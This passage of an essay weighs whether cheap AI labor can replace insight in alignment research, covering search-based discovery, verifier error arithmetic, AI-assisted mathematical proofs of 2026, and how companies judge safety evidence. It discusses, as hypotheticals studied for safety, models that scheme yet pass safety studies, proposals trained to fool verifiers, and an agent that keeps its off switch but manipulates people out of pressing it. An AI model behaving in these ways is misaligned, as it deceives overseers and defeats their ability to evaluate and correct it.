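| Emergent misalignment (2025) | None that predicted it | 6,000 examples and a short fine-tuning run | A related finding in the same month | Noticing something odd |
| Inoculation prompting (2025) | Related work in 2023, a strong hint in February 2025 | Often one added sentence | Two teams, announced together | The idea |

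Four of the five advances had clear precursors, and in most cases other groups were close to the same result, so progress in empirical alignment probably has not depended mainly on rare insights. Once someone had shown that a method could work, most of the further progress came from scaled effort, and cheap AI labor would probably have shortened that stage in all five cases. With that labor, researchers might also have found emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting some months earlier, but it is much less clear that they would have questioned superposition sooner.

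## Can insight be replaced by search if labor is plentiful?

The argument for replacing insight with search is that a new idea is a point in a very large space of possible ideas, and that a search with enough attempts and a good verifier (whatever tells good results from bad) will eventually find it. An automated search might have found inoculation prompting, for example, without anyone having an insight. If most missing ideas are like this, agendas that look limited by insight are actually limited by the number of attempts, and cheap AI labor would speed up almost all of them.

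### Discovery as problem solving

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell gave this argument its classic form. Around 1955 they began to build a theory of human problem solving, with computer programs as models, and Simon later extended it to science. *The Scientist as Problem Solver* (Simon, 1987) argues that scientists work much as chess players choose moves or doctors reach diagnoses, by trying possibilities selectively and using rules of thumb to decide what to try next. It also argues that what people call insight is just recognition, as when a geologist notices something in a rock that nobody else would. This position was unusual, since for much of the 20th century only a minority of philosophers of science thought their field should develop a theory of problem solving (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Scientific Discovery*).

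The simplest kind of search is generate-and-test, in which one process produces candidate solutions and another checks them. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw point out in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving* (1981) that this method can be applied to any problem but rarely succeeds if the candidates are random. Heuristic search does better because it modifies earlier candidates based on how they failed.

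Kepler's third law shows how short such a search can be. It relates the time P that a planet takes to orbit the sun to its distance d from the sun. Suppose a program tries all 25 formulas of the form P^a / d^b, where a and b are whole numbers from 1 to 5, and looks for one that gives the same value for every planet. Jupiter takes 11.86 times as long as Earth to orbit the sun and is 5.2 times as far away from it. The square of 11.86 and the cube of 5.2 are both about 141, so P²/d³ gives the same value for both planets. With every other formula, the two planets' values differ by more than a factor of two.

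Simon and colleagues built a program called BACON that found laws like this with a more selective search. Simon's *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* reports that 4 of 14 college students also found Kepler's law when given the data without being told what the numbers measured.

Simon also looked back at his own discoveries. In 1954 he explained why the second most common word in a book appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. He later learned that three other people had published closely related explanations, one of them in 1924, which fits the idea that anyone with the right background could have found the explanation by searching. But the key step came from picturing a series of pools, each filling the next, and Simon admits he can't explain where that picture came from.

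### Volume instead of taste

Anthropic made a modern version of the argument after nine Claude agents did so well on the weak-to-strong problem in April 2026. It suggested that agents running many cheap experiments might "brute force" their way to findings that would otherwise take a researcher with very good taste. Wen and colleagues add that if taste only means picking directions that turn out well, it is debatable whether research needs taste or just diversity. Their agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, and many ideas that sounded principled didn't work when the agents tried them.

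Some of the agents' success, though, came from what they knew rather than how much they tried. Wen and colleagues contrast their agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates ideas based only on their scores. If a promising method scores badly because one training setting was wrong, evolutionary search may abandon the whole direction. An agent can read the training logs, fix the setting and rerun the method. This is Simon's distinction between random candidates and heuristic search.

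The evidence on whether diversity matters is mixed. Different starting points helped in April, but in the August experiments Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how widely agents explored and how much they improved. They also found that novelty is easy to get. The winning method's novelty score for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 in the runs that allowed only surprising methods, while the human researchers' ideas for the same problem scored 36.

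In both experiments, agents searched a space that people had already laid out, with a score for every point in it. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, describes proposing research directions as the only meaningful role that people played in the April experiment, but people had also made the problem measurable. The results are good evidence that volume can replace taste within such a space, but we can learn little from them about where the space comes from.

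### Ideas outside the space

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that most scientists solve puzzles within a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and model solutions. Occasionally a revolution replaces the paradigm, and scientists ask different questions and accept different kinds of answers. A search within the old paradigm can't find the new one, however long it runs.

The students received two columns of numbers, and Kepler's law was a simple relation between them. An astronomer who believed that everything circled the Earth would have had no reason to record distances from the sun. With the wrong columns, all 25 formulas would fail, and trying thousands more would not help.

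Battleday and Gershman (2024) make the same objection in *Artificial intelligence for science* to a program that was said to have rediscovered oxygen. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that metals released a substance called phlogiston when heated. The program started from two statements: mercury consists of its ash plus phlogiston, and the ash consists of mercury plus a gas. Together they imply that the ash contains itself. The program looked for the smallest change that would remove the contradiction, and correctly identified oxygen as a component of the ash.

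Before Antoine Lavoisier, however, most chemists in continental Europe didn't think air took part in chemical combinations, so the program's second statement already contained much of the discovery. Lavoisier had to widen the subject to include air, measure the air around a reaction, and require the weights before and after to balance. The program's designers had also picked two useful facts out of many confusing and contradictory ones.

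Battleday and Gershman call deciding what a theory has to explain, and what constraints it has to satisfy, the hard problem of science. Once that is settled, finding the theory is the "easy" problem, even if it takes enormous effort. They describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems." They thought the hard problem was beyond the algorithms of 2024. That is a poor guide to what AI can do now, but the distinction is still useful. It explains why the search for better sparse autoencoders couldn't reveal that neurons might not need unmixing.

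Some questions can't be stated properly until someone has the right concept. In 1928 mathematicians could ask for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any statement of logic was provable. Nobody could prove that none existed until 1936, when Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined exactly what a mechanical procedure was. Researchers who want to prove that an AI system will stay correctable are in a similar position, because they don't yet have the definition that the proof would need.

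### Searching for a better space

Simon replies that scientists also search among problems, instruments and ways of representing a problem, so a change of paradigm is itself the result of a search. Simon and colleagues compare scientists doing revolutionary science to novices, who work by trial and error, because nobody has yet developed expert methods for new territory. Simon concedes that major discoveries often have to wait for a new representation, such as differential equations, or a new instrument, such as the thermometer.

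In principle, search can replace insight, since a search through all possible texts would eventually reach anything a researcher can write down. But there are 10^200 possible sequences of 50 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, so calling a 50-word definition the result of a search explains very little about how it was found. The search's success depends almost entirely on whatever makes the generator propose sensible definitions.

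A search among representations also needs a test, and the benefits of a new representation can take a long time to appear. When Copernicus put the sun at the center in 1543, his system predicted the positions of the planets about as well as the old one. A verifier that scored theories by accuracy would have given the two similar scores. Most of the improvement came more than sixty years later, when Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses.

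### Do hard problems need compelling insights?

Ngo (2022), in *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, proposes a rule of thumb for recognizing real progress. After an important breakthrough, people should be able to explain the key insight so that listeners think, "if that's true, it's a big deal," even if they aren't convinced that it is true. Einstein's idea that gravity is equivalent to acceleration passes this test easily, as do the main ideas of Darwin, Newton and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory.

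Ngo applied the rule to the leading alignment proposals of the time and found none with an insight strong enough to solve a hard version of the problem. In most of machine learning, people often get measurable improvements by trying new algorithms without much of a plan. Ngo thinks this fails in alignment because the same pressure that makes systems generally intelligent also tends to make them misaligned. Researchers who explore without a powerful insight would then be more likely to end up with a proposal whose flaw they can no longer see than with one that works.

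Ngo also gives some counterexamples. Someone who heard Turing describe his imaginary computing machine in 1936 could reasonably have wondered whether it was anything more than a complicated mess. In early quantum theory, physicists at first saw the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts as a trick to make the equations work. The idea looks rather like the product of a search, in which someone found a formula that fitted the data and others worked out later what it meant.

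The commenter adamShimi thought that Ngo was judging Einstein and Darwin by their finished theories but Turing by his first step. adamShimi argued that most great ideas grew out of earlier ones that were clumsy or wrong, and that a strict test for compelling insights would have eliminated those too early. Ngo liked this objection and replied that the main aim was to get people to say whether they had a promising insight or just the best lead available. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, objected that alignment is an engineering task, and that engineers reached space without any special insight, by improving many components and combining them.

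Drexler's point is strongest for agendas like safety training and AI control, where a collection of imperfect components can be useful, and weaker for agent foundations, where nobody can yet say what the components should achieve together.

Ngo's rule is usually an argument for insight, but if it were reliable, it would also make search easier. People could read a one-paragraph summary of each of a thousand AI-generated ideas and keep the few that would matter if true. The Turing example suggests they would throw out some good ones. A bigger worry is that many bad ones would pass, because language models are very good at making ideas sound compelling.

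### One right idea in ten thousand

Suppose agents produce 10,000 proposals for solving an alignment problem, and only one is right. A verifier accepts the right proposal but also wrongly accepts 1% of the bad ones, so about 100 bad proposals pass along with it. If a researcher needs a week to examine each survivor properly, finding the right one could take two years.

In general, the number of false survivors for each true one is

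((1 − p) / p) × (f / s)

where p is the share of proposals that are right, f is the share of bad proposals that the verifier accepts, and s is the share of right proposals that it accepts. In the example, p is 0.0001, f is 0.01 and s is 1. The table shows how the result changes with a better generator or a better verifier, keeping s at 1.

| Share of proposals that are right | Verifier passes 10% of bad ones | Passes 1% | Passes 0.01% | Passes one in a million |
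|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A proof checker does about as well as the verifier in the last column, or better, as long as the statement it checks is the one people care about. It accepts almost nothing false, so even a poor generator is useful if it can make many attempts. With a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers, the generator has to be right about one time in a hundred before an accepted answer is as likely to be true as false.

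The formula doesn't include the number of proposals. If agents produce a million proposals instead of 10,000, researchers get about 100 right ones and 10,000 wrong ones that pass the verifier, and each survivor still has only a 1% chance of being right. More labor makes it more likely that the right idea is among the proposals, but it makes the survivors more trustworthy only if researchers use it to improve the generator or the verifier.

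Making either the generator or the verifier ten times better reduces the number of false survivors per true one equally, but a better generator also needs only a tenth as many attempts. However, a better generator may make the verifier less reliable. If a new model is right ten times as often, but its bad proposals are also ten times as likely to fool the verifier, there are still 100 false survivors for every true one. This could easily happen if developers train the model to get proposals accepted, and it is close to the danger that Ngo describes.

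Adding a second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each check passes 1% of bad proposals. Out of 10,000 bad proposals, the first check passes 100, and a second, independent check passes only one of those. If the second check instead misses half of what the first one missed, 50 remain.

Testing many methods can also make the best one look better than it is when results are noisy, as they were in the August experiments. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of about 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high. With 10,000 methods, it would be almost 12 points too high. Retesting the winner on fresh data, if there is any, removes most of this bias and takes little extra work.

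### When search is enough

Search can replace insight when people can specify the goal, a verifier can reliably recognize success, each trial takes little time and compute, and the attempts differ from one another. The weak-to-strong problem nearly met all of these conditions because it had a single score, each training run took less than two hours, and the researchers' hints kept the agents' ideas from getting too similar.

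A large search can be much less likely to succeed than it looks if its attempts are similar. If each of 10,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the attempts are variations on only 50 ideas, each with that same 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Running more copies of the same model with the same instructions may therefore add very little.

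The price of a trial matters just as much. At the April experiment's rate of $22 an hour, 10,000 five-hour attempts would cost $1.1 million, which an AI company could easily afford. Nobody could afford 10,000 attempts if each one required pretraining a large model, even if the labor were free. A good guess about which five experiments to run is therefore still valuable in pretraining research.

Research on latent knowledge fails a different condition, because it has no verifier for cases where people don't know the answer. Agent foundations lacks even a target, so researchers searching for a good definition of a correctable agent have no obvious way to recognize success.

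Agents could still help there by searching for counterexamples. Showing that a definition is wrong is often much easier than showing that it is right. The falling rock, for example, is enough to rule out the simplest definition of an agent. Suppose agents can find a convincing counterexample to 90% of bad definitions. If one definition in 10,000 is right, that still leaves about 1,000 bad ones for each good one. Four such tests that made independent mistakes would reduce this to about one, but researchers would first have to think of four sufficiently different ways for a definition to fail.

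## What does AI's record in mathematics show about conceptual breakthroughs?

Mathematics should be the easiest place for search to replace insight, because mathematicians state their problems exactly and can check proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. In 2026 AI companies put a huge amount of labor into mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the start of this effort to May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had solved a somewhat famous problem for the first time. Six months later, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

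The proof surprised even experts. In March, Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at UCLA, said he was pretty sure that the Riemann hypothesis would need a new type of mathematics or a new link between unconnected areas. Zador notes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October, five weeks before the proof, Tao still thought the problem was beyond AI and guessed that people and AI might make further progress around 2050.

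If mathematicians can be this wrong about which problems need a conceptual breakthrough, alignment researchers could also be wrong when they call an agenda limited by insight. How much they should doubt that judgment depends on what AI contributed to each mathematical result.

| Result in 2026 | When people posed the problem | What people contributed | What AI contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes blowup with an outside force (September) | 2000, in its prize form | The main strategy | The missing step and the full proof |
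| Navier–Stokes blowup without a force (November) | 2000, in its prize form | An expected strategy, and direction | Much of the proof |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | 1859 | A starting point and direction | Most of the later steps |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture (November) | 2009 | The conjecture and the reason it matters | The proof |
| Linear-time minimum spanning trees (November) | Decades ago | Checking and simplifying | The main ideas |

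### Building a blowup out of layers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars to anyone who could settle whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. The prize's rules allow an outside force to push the fluid, as long as the force is smooth.

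Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had spent several years on a strategy for this. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, explains it using a general equation:

N(u) = f

Here u is the fluid's motion, f is the outside force, and N stands for the laws of motion. A mathematician starts with a gentle motion and adds a layer of finer, faster swirls shortly before the planned moment of blowup. Each of the infinitely many layers after that is finer and faster than the last and appears closer to that moment. If the layers add speeds of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the total speed has no limit.

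Each new layer also changes the force that the equation requires. To keep that change small, the layer has to be close to something the fluid would do by itself on top of the existing motion:

N(u_old + u_new) − N(u_old) ≈ 0

A small force isn't necessarily smooth, though. Suppose layer k has ripples of frequency 10^k and needs an extra force of strength 10^(−3k). The total force is tiny. But a smooth force must also have a finite slope, a finite slope of the slope, and so on, and taking the slope each time multiplies layer k's contribution by about 10^k. After the third time, every layer contributes about 1, and infinitely many layers can add up to infinity. If the strength fell as 10^(−k²) instead, the contributions would eventually shrink very fast as k grew, however many times the slope was taken, and the force would be smooth.

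By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a blowup with a rough force for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the remaining step was to make the force smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, did this for the Euler equations in August 2026 with a lot of help from language models. OpenAI's agents did it for the Navier–Stokes equations in September.

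This looks more like extending an existing concept than creating a new one. People came up with the idea of stacking layers, and Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. But the remaining step was far from routine, since the two people who understood the method best hadn't managed it. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock."

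### A hundred years of agent time

OpenAI describes its search in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1, its researchers heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They assigned agents to all the open ones and gave different groups different versions of each problem. After about 100 agents solved a related question about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They later used a coding agent to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

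A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time if all of them worked throughout. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. People supplied very little of the mathematics, but they decided which problem looked promising and when to share ideas between groups.

The credit is disputed. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI turned its attention to outside forces, an often-ignored part of the prize problem, after learning of the pair's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it considers this unlikely. Both sides acknowledge that there was a rumor, and even that was useful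 because it suggested that a problem people had worked on for decades was now within reach, which is a kind of hint that alignment researchers rarely get.

In November Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a blowup can happen without any outside force, again with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof follows one of the paths experts expected. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats its shape at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The strategy was again known, but carrying it out took an enormous amount of skilled work.

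### The Riemann hypothesis

Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the points where the zeta function equals zero all lie in a strip. The Riemann hypothesis says that these zeros lie on the strip's center line. Their positions determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) points out that AI had already proved that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line, out of a possible 1/2.

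*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the theorem. The hard estimate is that, over very long ranges of x, certain weighted sums over the primes stay below about x^0.5, with a tiny addition to the exponent. A zero to the right of the center line, say at 0.6 instead of 0.5, would push such a sum to roughly x^0.6 somewhere in those ranges. When x is 10^20, that is a hundred times too large, so no such zero can exist. A known symmetry then rules out zeros on the left.

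Alpöge and Claude got the estimate by adapting an argument by Sergei Stepanov, who had dealt with a similar problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity. For example, (x − 1)³ has the root 1 three times, which one can see by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent, because a number such as 7 can't be differentiated in the same way.

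*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Alpöge says the pair imitated multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, which are established operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested using about √x lifts, or a million when x is a trillion. Alpöge expects this detail alone to astonish other mathematicians. He had started them on combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided them to the right version of the problem. He says Claude then far outpaced him.

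Stepanov's argument and theta lifts both existed already, but nobody had joined them in this way. The proof therefore seems to fit the part of Tao's March prediction about a new connection better than the part about a new type of mathematics. Tao's early impression is that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and other fields. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio sees most of the last 50 years of number theory in the proof.

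Zador, who isn't a mathematician, tried to measure this breadth by having Claude sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between them joined different fields, both the highest figures among the five proofs. The sorting relied largely on the names of files and results, so the numbers are rough, but they are consistent with what the experts say. A person can know two or three fields well enough to notice an unexpected connection between them, while a language model can look for such connections across all fields.

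Any judgment of the proof's novelty is provisional, because people don't understand the proof yet and it may contain a concept that mathematicians will later name and teach. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines five days later. Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still leaves thirteen statements to be proved in ordinary mathematical language.

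Claude's work also involved much more human direction than OpenAI's. One expert worked closely with Claude throughout the announcement's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16. Most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each.

### A conjecture that people had prepared

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is the clearest example of how people and AI have divided the work. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers can be dramatically faster on problems without special structure. In 2009 they turned this loose question into a statement about polynomials.

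The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree d whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. According to the conjecture, if such a polynomial's value varies by a reasonable amount from one set of inputs to another, then at least one input must have a noticeable influence on it, meaning at least 1 divided by some fixed power of d, however many inputs there are. The conjecture doesn't apply to the average of a million inputs, which has degree 1 and which each input can change by only a millionth, because that average hardly varies when the inputs are random.

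This matters for quantum computing because the chance that a quantum computer answers "yes" after reading its input T times is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. If such polynomials always have influential inputs, an ordinary computer can read those first and soon predict the quantum computer's answer in most cases. Aaronson and Ambainis proved that their conjecture would rule out dramatic quantum speedups for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs.

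The conjecture then stayed open for 17 years. A proof announced in 2019 was wrong, according to Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). According to Swayne's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found a correct proof on the third day of a run.

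Most experts already believed the result. Long before AI could help, people had done the conceptual work that made it possible to search for a proof. They had chosen a precise statement that settled the original question and turned out to be true.

### An algorithm, and an answer nobody expected

The new algorithm for minimum spanning trees is the best example of AI supplying a result's main ideas. The problem is to connect a set of towns as cheaply as possible, given the cost of each possible road. In the 1990s researchers found a method that uses random choices and takes time proportional to the number of roads, but for decades nobody could match that speed without randomness. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an equally fast algorithm that uses no randomness. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they described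 the main ideas as "entirely generated by AI" and limited their own role to verifying, simplifying and clarifying them.

That is strong evidence against the view that AI only fills in details. But the target was clear. A student can understand what a linear-time algorithm for this problem has to do, and anyone patient enough can check whether a proposed one does it.

Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of another famous conjecture on the same day. Leslie Valiant had conjectured in the 1970s that the permanent of a table of numbers is much harder to compute than the determinant. (For a two-by-two table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc.) The companies proved slightly different bounds, so the proofs are probably not copies of each other. People had failed to prove the conjecture for more than forty years, but the timing of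 the two proofs suggests that the idea had become easy to find, at least with AI.

The next day OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply large matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices the way students learn takes about n³ steps, but Volker Strassen showed in the 1960s that about n^2.81 is enough. OpenAI had found a method in October that lowered the exponent to 9/4, and now it proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected any proof of this kind to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous problem in computer science. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the best possible exponent was 2.

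This result is important for judging AI's originality because the system answered a precisely stated open question rather than confirming what experts already believed.

### New objects, but few new questions

None of these cases quite shows AI proposing a definition, conjecture or theory that mathematicians then build on. In the closest cases, AI created new objects to answer someone else's question.

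In July, Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a system of polynomials can be reversed, with a single counterexample. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* describes the result. Aaronson also lists a construction of non-sofic groups among AI's results. Sofic groups are those that finite rearrangements of objects can approximate well, and mathematicians had wondered for a quarter of a century whether every group is sofic. AI produced the first exceptions, but people had defined the property and asked the question.

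AI agents can also change direction when an idea fails. In August, someone at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but produced a new result about the zeros. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) follows one of the agents for three and a half hours. Another copy of Claude had told the agent to develop a particular idea. The agent found the idea empty, then used the same mathematical object in a way its instructions hadn't suggested. This is a small example of the judgment people call research taste, though the agent was still working on the problem it had been given.

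In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates compares the proof to Move 37, the strange and brilliant move that surprised Go experts when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016. The comparison is good, and it also shows a limit. Move 37 was highly original, but people had fixed the rules of Go, and nobody disputed what counted as winning.

Two things limit what we can conclude from the lack of new theories. Mathematicians usually need years to tell whether a definition is valuable, and most of these results are less than three months old. AI companies also have strong reasons to choose famous problems with clear answers, because solving one gets headlines, while people can debate whether a new definition is promising. Tao considers solving such problems only a proxy for developing understanding, so the achievements that are easiest to announce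 aren't necessarily the ones mathematicians value most.

### Proving the wrong theorem about an off switch

Zador compares AI's approach to Deep Blue's, which used search to beat Garry Kasparov at chess. If a theorem is provable, a proof from the axioms exists before anyone looks for it, and the difficulty is finding it among an enormous number of other chains of deductions. For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had even written the target statement in Lean before the search began.

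Alignment theorists often can't state exactly what they want proved. Suppose a theorist wants an agent that people can correct, and asks an AI system to prove that there is an agent that never disables its off switch. The system can finish in seconds by describing an agent that never does anything. The theorist then adds that the agent must complete its job whenever nobody presses the switch. Now the system describes an agent that leaves the switch alone but talks people out of pressing it. Lean would accept both proofs, because both theorems are true. To exclude the second agent, the theorist has to define the difference between informing people and manipulating them, and the field has been stuck at roughly that point for years.

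AI labor would still help by making each round much faster. A theorist who once took months to find a loophole in a definition might now find it the same afternoon. ARC went through a round like this when it noticed that the "explanation" its estimators used could simply contain the answer. But finding a loophole doesn't provide a definition that closes it, and the theorist may not be able to tell whether any loopholes remain.

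Aaronson and Ambainis had an advantage over alignment theorists because they could prove that their statement about polynomials implied the fact about quantum computers that they cared about. An alignment theorist can prove that a formal agent has a formal property, but no theorem yet connects that property to how a trained neural network will treat real people, which is what the theorist cares about.

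### Which alignment problems are already mathematical?

Debate theory is the closest to ordinary mathematics. It uses many of the same tools as the computer science results above, and its main open question can be stated exactly once researchers specify a model of the judge and a limit on the debaters' computing power.

AI has already advanced a field close to debate theory. One of the AI results that Aaronson lists is a theorem about parallel repetition for quantum games. In these games, a referee questions players who may be cheating, and the theorem concerns how quickly their chance of success falls when the referee plays many copies of the game at once. A system that can prove this could probably prove new theorems about debate. However, AI does not seem to have proved an important one so far, and the assumptions about human judges would still need evidence from people.

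ARC's estimation problem is partly mathematical. AI helped contestants raise their scores in ARC's competition, but mostly not with the kind of idea ARC hoped for, as one would expect when the score measures only part of the goal. The only requirement that still lacks an exact definition is that the estimate be "mechanistic". If someone found one, ARC's central conjecture might become as good a target for AI as the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was.

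Only small parts of the work on correctable agents and latent knowledge take this form, such as the question of whether one proposed design works in one toy world.

The record in mathematics therefore makes any alignment problem with an exact statement look much more labor-limited than it did a year ago, even if experts believe it needs a deep new idea, as they believed about the Riemann hypothesis. The evidence is much weaker for problems that don't yet have an exact statement, because people had supplied the statements in all the famous mathematical cases.

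Researchers could test that remaining ability directly by training a model only on text written before 2009, giving it the loose question that Aaronson and Ambainis started from, and seeing whether it proposes a conjecture as useful as theirs. Experts could judge the answer fairly well, since they now know which formulations were fruitful. The main obstacle is having to pretrain a capable model from scratch on much less text, which costs far more than running a thousand agents on a problem that already has a name.

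## Does judging the results become the limit once labor is cheap?

A computer could check every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines of Lean to know it was correct. Alignment researchers rarely have a checker like that. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues' agents submitted 1,601 methods for fixing misbehaving models. Benchmarks could rank them, but a researcher who spent half a day judging each one properly would have needed more than three years.

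With cheap AI labor, agents could produce results much faster than anyone can interpret them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes the general problem that even if reasoning becomes abundant, scientists still have to choose which ideas are worth testing and when to stop. Alignment researchers also have to decide whether all the results together show that a model is safe.

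### From thousands of results to one probability

Bowkis and colleagues imagine a company where human researchers and each generation of AI agents study the next generation together. They produce an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next generation isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agents, which then help to assess their own successors. A mistake in one assessment can therefore affect all later ones.

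This plan could fail because agents sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to align the next generation. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside. They focus on a company whose agents aren't scheming and whose assessment looks convincing but is wrong.

They think this could easily happen because the assessment depends on two fuzzy tasks that people tend to get wrong in systematic ways. The first is measuring what the company actually cares about, which requires judging how informative the usual proxies are about the new agents. People would make most of these judgments at first. Later, agents would also invent the metrics, and a flaw in a metric would affect all the research that relied on it. The second task is combining many pieces of evidence that may share the same weaknesses.

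Scientists have often misjudged evidence. In the 19th century, most physicists believed in the aether, a substance that supposedly carried light waves, without good evidence for it. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because people kept testing their ideas. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because a company might deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the mistake in its assessment.

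That argument holds up well for the final assessment but less well for everyday research. Interpretability researchers spent about three years on a premise that many now doubt, and they still had time to question it.

### Ten studies that share an assumption

Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 20% chance its new model is scheming. Agents run ten studies, and the model passes all of them. A model that isn't scheming passes each study 90% of the time. A scheming model passes 30% of the time if the study's main assumption is right, for instance that scheming shows up in a model's written reasoning. But there is a 10% chance the assumption is wrong, and in that case a scheming model also passes 90% of the time.

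Overall, the chance that a scheming model passes one study is

0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36

This is 0.4 times the chance for a model that isn't scheming. If every study relies on a different assumption, each pass multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.4. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 38,000.

If all ten studies rely on the same assumption, there is a 10% chance that none of them reveals anything. The ten passes together then multiply the odds by

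0.9 × (0.3 / 0.9)^10 + 0.1 ≈ 0.1

and the chance of scheming is about 1 in 41. A company that treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 900, even if every study reported its results accurately.

| Studies passed | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 3.2% |
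| 10 | 0.003% | 2.4% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 2.4% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would therefore achieve almost nothing. If the company instead based five of the original ten studies on one assumption and the other five on an unrelated one, the chance of scheming would fall to about 0.27%. Cheap labor makes the extra ninety studies easy to run, but someone has to notice that the first ten share an assumption and think of a way to do without it.

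Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten papers all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared interpretability technique, but others appear only when someone considers a whole group of papers together. A company could avoid much of this problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but then it would have to trust whoever chose them, probably another agent.

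### Why AI's mistakes could be harder to catch

Human researchers make correlated mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those made by AI agents to be harder to find. The most convincing reason is that developers train agents on human approval. This training removes mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones that reviewers miss.

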